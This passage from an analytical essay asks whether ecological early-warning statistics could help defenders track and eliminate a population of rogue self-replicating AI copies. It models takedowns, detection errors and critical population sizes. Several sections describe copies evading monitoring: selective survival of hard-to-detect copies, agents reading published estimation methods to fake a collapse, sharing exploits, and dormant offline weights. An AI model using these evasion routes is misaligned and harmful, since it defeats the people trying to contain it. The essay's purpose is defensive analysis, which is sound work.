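| 100% | 1,000 | 2,500 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 500 | 625 | 250 | 0.64 |
| 25% | 250 | 156 | 188 | 0.41 |

When detection falls from 50% to 25%, the autocorrelation therefore jumps in any window that spans the change, then settles at a lower level than before. Both shifts are unrelated to how quickly the population recovers. There is less of this noise if defenders detect the same visible machines every day, but they are then following a fixed subgroup that may not behave like the rest.

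An analyst can partly correct for random errors by dividing the correlation between counts two days apart by the correlation between counts one day apart. The errors reduce both correlations by the same proportion, so they cancel in the division. In the example with equal variances, the errors reduce the two-day correlation from 0.81 to 0.405 and the one-day correlation from 0.90 to 0.45. Dividing 0.405 by 0.45 gives 0.90, the true one-day correlation. The correction needs a longer record than the simple calculation because sampling errors in both correlations affect the result. It also fails if the errors persist from day to day, as they would if a monitoring system went down for a week.

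## Whether defenders could read the signals in a rogue AI population

Accurate counts would help defenders only if the population behaved like those for which the signals work. According to Boettiger and colleagues, the best-established cases share a rapid change, a bifurcation that causes it, and slower recovery beforehand. There seem to be no published studies of warning signals in AI populations, computer malware or digital organisms, so any judgment about whether a rogue AI population would meet these conditions has to rest on ecology and a few models.

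Existing warning schemes for AI do not cover warning signals in rogue AI populations. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven indicators of how a system behaves, such as scheming, deception and resistance to shutdown, but none of how many copies exist. EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* offers a model as one component of an early warning system for the governance of AI development. The closest work is Crawley and Tanaka's *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026), which models when a population of agents pursuing unintended goals grows or dies out but does not compute any warning signals.

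### Whether the population settles at a level

In the simplest version of Crawley and Tanaka's model, each agent independently tries to set up more agents. An attempt succeeds with probability q and then adds κ agents on average. Each round, the population also loses a share μ of its members, so it grows by κq − μ per agent. The population grows exponentially if this number is positive and shrinks exponentially if it is negative. Either way, it has no stable level.

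When a population has no stable level, its recovery rate doesn't indicate how close it is to collapse, because the rate can be zero even while the population thrives, as in the rescue example. Zhou and Freeman expect a small replicator on household devices to have a doubling time of days. If it doubled every three days, a single copy would take about two months to reach a million, and until then defenders should watch the growth rate.

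Growth has to stop eventually, because vulnerable machines run out or because a larger population is easier to find. Crawley and Tanaka leave both effects out of their main model, but they work out a version in which agents interfere with each other as their numbers rise. With their illustrative settings, the population grows only when it has between 761 and 2,610 agents. Above that range it shrinks to 2,610, and below it the population dies out, so this version has a strong Allee effect and a fold bifurcation.

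The same equations give a recovery rate, which Crawley and Tanaka did not calculate. The table assumes that a successful round adds one agent for each existing one and that observers count the agents once per round.

| Share lost per round | Critical size | Stable level | Recovery rate per round | Lag-1 autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 86 | 6,600 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 18% | 270 | 4,480 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
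| 20% | 761 | 2,610 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 20.5% (threshold) | 1,500 | 1,500 | 0 | 1 |

Critical slowing down occurs here, but it would be hard to use as a warning. The autocorrelation is already 0.90 well before the threshold, because in this model a change in population size alters the success rate only slightly. By the sampling formula used for the logistic example, distinguishing an autocorrelation of 0.90 from one of 0.98 would take about 300 counts in each window. An observer would notice much sooner that the population had fallen from 6,600 to 2,610.

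Capable agents might not crowd each other. Crawley and Tanaka point out that if surplus agents can sit idle or split into independent groups, the group's useful work levels off instead of falling, and the upper limit disappears. A stable level would then depend on something outside the agents' control, such as the supply of vulnerable machines.

### Whether a small population fails

If a rogue AI population had a critical size below which it collapsed, defenders would not have to find every copy. The cost of computing does not create a critical size by itself. If each copy has to earn its own rent, a copy that cannot pay shuts down however many others exist, and copies on stolen machines may pay no rent. A critical size arises only if copies share costs or depend on each other's work.

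Collaboration is a more plausible source of a critical size. In Crawley and Tanaka's main model, agents divide up the search for a way into new machines, so a larger group fails less often. In their example, 16 agents succeed in 10% of rounds, but the population needs a 20% success rate to replace its losses. It reaches that rate at about 463 agents. A smaller population declines and a larger one grows without limit, even though no individual agent has become more capable.

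The critical size is very sensitive to how much each doubling of the group helps. Crawley and Tanaka estimated this gain from OpenAI's published results for 1, 4 and 16 agents on a test of writing software exploits. Their estimates ranged from 0.025 to 0.069, compared with 0.035 in the example. With everything else unchanged, the critical size would range from about 90 to 1,800 across those estimates. They treat these fits only as a consistency check, since each rests on three points and the test did not involve replication.

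Small populations can also die out when their members don't need to cooperate. *Avida* is a platform on which short computer programs copy themselves and mutate. In *Different evolutionary paths to complexity for small and large populations* (2016), 47 of the populations of ten programs died out during 250,000 generations, while every population of 30 or more survived. Those 47 populations had accumulated harmful mutations until their offspring could no longer reproduce. An AI model that copies its files exactly would not have this problem, unless the copies also edited themselves.

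### Shocks, comparisons and enough time

The theory behind early warning signals assumes small, frequent shocks. Machines that break down or get routine security updates would provide some of these, but large takedowns could hide their effects. Suppose a population of 1,000 normally fluctuates with a standard deviation of 20 and recovers at 0.2 a day. If a takedown removes half of it on day 10 of a 30-day window, the standard deviation in that window rises to about 130, entirely because of the takedown. An analyst would have to start a new window after the effects of each takedown have worn off.

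That leaves defenders only the time between countermeasures to measure the signals. In the logistic example, detecting even a large rise in autocorrelation took 72 daily counts per window, for a population that could double in a little over a day. The window needed scales with the doubling time, so a population that doubled every three days would need about 190 days, and one that doubled every hour would need less than three. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that each successful copy took about 50 minutes in one laboratory test. But defenders would be unlikely to leave a slower population on household devices alone for the six months needed to get a good estimate.

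Defenders would not leave a rogue AI population alone to serve as a control. They could run the same agent on an isolated network, but it would face none of the real defences there. They could also stagger takedowns across countries, so that each country serves for a while as a comparison for the others. Counting ordinary malware with the same monitors would help too, because a simultaneous fall in the malware and rogue AI counts would suggest a change in monitoring.

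Ordinary malware can obscure warning signals if monitors mistake it for rogue copies. Arnold and Ferrari (2025), in *Diagnostic Uncertainty Limits the Potential of Early Warning Signals*, simulated a similar problem with measles, which can be confused with other illnesses that cause rashes. They compared 100 series approaching an outbreak with 100 that were not. With a perfect test, the trend in variance separated the two groups with an AUC of about 0.70. They then simulated a test that was right 90% of the time, with about seven times as many cases of background disease. This made little difference when the background disease was steady, but when it came in epidemics, the AUC of every signal fell to within 0.05 of the 0.5 expected from guessing. Malware also spreads in waves, so defenders would need a very accurate way of identifying rogue copies.

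Defenders who judged the signals only by the rogue populations they had wiped out would commit the prosecutor's fallacy. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) reports a simulation in which 266 of 1,000 populations collapsed by chance, although they were not approaching a bifurcation.

### How copies might adapt

Adaptation can remove both the danger of collapse and its warning signal, hide an approaching collapse, or produce a warning when no collapse is near. Rogue copies could cause any of these, depending on how they change.

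If the population adapted within days, the danger of collapse and the warning signal would mainly disappear together. Suppose replication depended only on the setup task in which, as Nolan reports, notes from earlier copies improved success, and each success added one copy. The population could at first withstand losses of up to 45% per round, and later up to 84%. A clean-up that removed half the copies each round would put the early generations on course to die out, but not the later ones. Recovery would speed up, and the warning signal would correctly fade. But while the better copies were taking over, the signals could rise falsely, as they did in the removal model when resistance spread.

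Such a rescue would be more abrupt if copies shared improvements directly. If every copy adopts an improvement overnight, no resistant type gradually makes up a larger share of the population, so defenders lose that early sign of recovery. Crawley and Tanaka note that the agents that attacked Hugging Face already shared discoveries about vulnerabilities directly.

Sharing could also mask the warning signs of collapse, because it makes copies alike. If all the copies come to rely on the same security flaw, a single patch can stop them all, and until then the population would look healthy in the counts. This masking depends on the copies having no other flaw to exploit. A laboratory worm described on the machine-learning security site CleverHans finds and exploits varied flaws as it spreads, so patching one flaw would not stop it.

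Selection for copies that are hard to detect would produce a false warning of collapse. Suppose a population has 500 conspicuous copies, of which defenders detect 80%, and 500 discreet ones, of which they detect 10%. The first count is 450. Defenders remove every copy they have detected, which leaves 100 conspicuous copies and 450 discreet ones, so the next count is 125. After another round of removals, the count is about 57, which is 87% lower than the first, but 425 of the original 1,000 copies are still running.

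Takedowns remove the copies that are easiest to find, so a rogue AI population can become harder to detect without any copy intending it. If the discreet copies pass on their habits, later generations will also be harder to find and will lose fewer members to takedowns. The true recovery rate and the tipping point then both rise, while the count of detected copies falls as if the population were collapsing. However, a copy that hides by using little computing power probably also replicates slowly. In that case the population really would recover more slowly after a takedown, even though it could withstand more pressure than before.

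### Takedowns as measured shocks

The best argument for using the signals is that defenders can repeatedly disturb the population and record how much they removed, which field biologists can rarely do. Independent estimates of the population's size after a partial takedown would show how its growth depends on its size.

If each remaining copy spreads faster after a takedown, the copies were probably competing for machines, and the population was near a stable level. If growth per copy does not change, the population is growing freely. If growth per copy slows, the copies probably depend on each other, and there may be a critical size below which the population shrinks. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, where a successful round adds one agent for each existing agent, 1,000 agents grow by 2.1% a round, 500 grow by 0.2%, and 250 shrink by 1.7%. Two such cuts in quick succession would succeed,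 but the same two far apart might fail because the population could regrow in between.

Defenders could also use takedowns to make Wissel's extrapolation for a population at a stable level. Suppose routine clean-up removes 10% of copies a day, and after a small extra takedown the population recovers half the loss in five days. Defenders then raise the clean-up to 18% a day, and recovering half the loss from another small takedown takes 12 days. The recovery rate has fallen from 0.14 to 0.06 per day. If the population follows the removal model, a straight line through those values reaches zero at a clean-up rate of about 24% a day. Defenders would then know roughly how much more clean-up they needed, which they could not learn from the count alone.

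But defenders would need more than two takedowns. If each one removes 200 of 1,000 copies and the daily estimates have an error of 10%, a single takedown at each clean-up rate gives a difference of only 1.5 standard errors. About four at each rate would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even this estimate assumes defenders know the stable level exactly.

Researchers could test the method in a laboratory before anyone needed it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes a self-replication test in which an automated process periodically scales down the services an agent has deployed. Researchers could calculate a recovery rate from how quickly the number of services returned after each cut. They should include several types of agent, because Chen and colleagues found that the return time of a single yeast strain stopped working as a signal once another strain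 competed with it.

Defenders could also count transfers of model files, which are a rough equivalent of births. In *Early warning signals for critical transitions: A generalized modeling approach*, fifteen observations of population size and birth rate gave clear warning before a simulated population with an Allee effect collapsed. Autocorrelation needs far more observations, but this method requires some knowledge of how the population works, and the simulation had no equivalent of hidden copies.

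Seized copies could help explain a change in the signals. Harris and colleagues suggested that a warning about malaria should prompt checks for underlying changes such as drug resistance. Defenders could likewise compare the newest seized copies with older ones whenever recovery speeds up or the count falls unexpectedly.

Defenders can observe some of the limits on a population even when they can't see its members. For example, they can scan the internet for devices that still have a known flaw. If a worm finds targets by trying addresses at random, halving the number of vulnerable devices roughly halves its success rate. Defenders could therefore estimate how the pressure on the population is changing without counting copies, which would help them interpret any change in recovery.

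### The case against

Defenders who can count copies well enough to compute autocorrelation can probably measure more directly whether the population is shrinking. If investigators follow 200 copies on decoy machines and find that the copies set up 160 successors before stopping, the reproduction number is about 0.8, with a standard error of about 0.06, so the population is shrinking. A trend in variance would add little to this evidence.

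Warning signals would be most useful for a population that holds steady under constant clean-up. Its reproduction number is close to 1 whether it is robust or near collapse, so defenders can tell how much more pressure it can take only from its recovery rate or a model. This situation is narrow, since the population must have stopped growing, and defenders must be able to count it reliably for weeks or months without changing their response.

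Takedowns are also less controlled than laboratory shocks. They remove the most visible copies rather than a random sample, and defenders usually close the security hole at the same time. The population that recovers next therefore has different members and a different environment, while Wissel's extrapolation assumes that only the pressure has changed. Staggering takedowns by country would control for the new environment, unless the copies share what they learn across borders.

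A more serious problem is that the copies might respond to the monitoring. Unlike fish, AI agents could read the published methods for estimating their numbers and reduce their activity after a takedown, so that a thriving population looked like a dying one. There is no evidence that agents have done this, but the possibility is a further reason to give little weight to any measurement the copies can control, such as the traffic they send.

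Nobody can yet say how often the signals would be right. The detection rate, false-alarm rate and base rate are all unknown because there are no records of rogue populations that collapsed or survived. Air and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations. Simulations can give rough numbers, but these would depend on the most doubtful assumptions, above all how visible the copies are.

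On balance, the objections to computing variance and autocorrelation from a count of copies outweigh the case for it. There is a much better case for measuring growth after takedowns, because this needs less data and can show whether the population has a stable level or a critical size.

### What each mistake would cost

*The problem of detrending when analysing potential indicators of disease elimination* raises the defenders' question in the context of disease: "how do we know when we can relax control?" Defenders would stop too early if they mistook concealment for collapse, and would spend money on a population that was already dying if they mistook collapse for recovery.

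Malaria has also returned outside Sri Lanka after a campaign ended too early. The World Health Organization abandoned its global malaria eradication programme in 1969 because of funding shortages and drug resistance. According to *Prospects for detecting early warning signals in discrete event sequence data*, the disease then re-emerged in Europe, and stopping any campaign too soon can set control back by decades.

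The size of the loss from rogue AI is very uncertain. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* asked experts about worms that people launch with the help of AI. Their median estimate of expected damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year, when they assumed the capability was widely available. The sample was small, and a worm with a human operator may do more or less harm than one without.

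Suppose that another month of clean-up costs $10 million and a resurgence would cost $10 billion. If that month would eliminate any remaining copies, defenders should stop only when the chance that any copy survives is below one in a thousand. Warning signals could not show that the chance is this low, because with so few copies left there is almost nothing to count.

A period without sightings is better evidence, but its strength depends on what the surviving copies are doing. Suppose defenders have a 1% chance of detecting any given copy each day. If one copy were left and the population doubled every three days, defenders should expect about six sightings in three weeks, and the chance of no sightings would be about 0.2%. A single copy that did not replicate would have a three-in-four chance of going unseen for a month. Defenders would need 15 months to have a 99% chance of finding it,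 and weights stored on a machine that is switched off might never be detected.

This suggests continuing monitoring, which takes fewer resources, for longer than active clean-up. Once several doubling times have passed without a sighting, defenders could reduce clean-up, provided they kept the monitors running for years and could restart clean-up quickly. They should allow for a lower detection rate than before, since the last survivors are likely to be the hardest to see.

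Continuing too long usually does less harm than stopping too early, but aggressive measures could block legitimate AI agents or disconnect working machines, and further takedowns favour whichever copies hide best. Support may also run out. Drake and Hay observe that campaigns against disease struggle to maintain political will as cases decline, partly because each further case prevented costs more. Defenders who have raised several false alarms about a recovery may find it harder to get support when a real one begins.

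### What defenders might observe

Most observations have an innocent explanation as well as a worrying one, so the last column of the table lists what defenders would need to rule out before acting.

| Observation | What it would suggest | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The count falls, and so does an estimate from two independent monitors | A real decline | Copies have moved somewhere that neither monitor can see |
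| The count falls, but the independent estimate does not | Concealment | One monitor has failed or changed its method |
| Variance and autocorrelation rise while the count falls | A stable population is nearing collapse | A takedown, a drop in detection or a new variant taking over |
| Each return after a takedown is slower than the last | Clean-up is close to the level needed for elimination | Survivors are returning quickly but are harder to see, or replicate slowly to stay hidden |
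| Growth per copy falls after a takedown | Copies depend on each other, so there may be a critical size | The takedown removed the fastest-spreading copies or closed their way in |
| One variant makes up more of the seized copies | Adaptation, and rescue if the variant's own numbers are growing | Defenders are searching more of the devices that it uses |
| No sightings for a month | No copies are actively spreading | Copies are dormant, stored offline or much better hidden |
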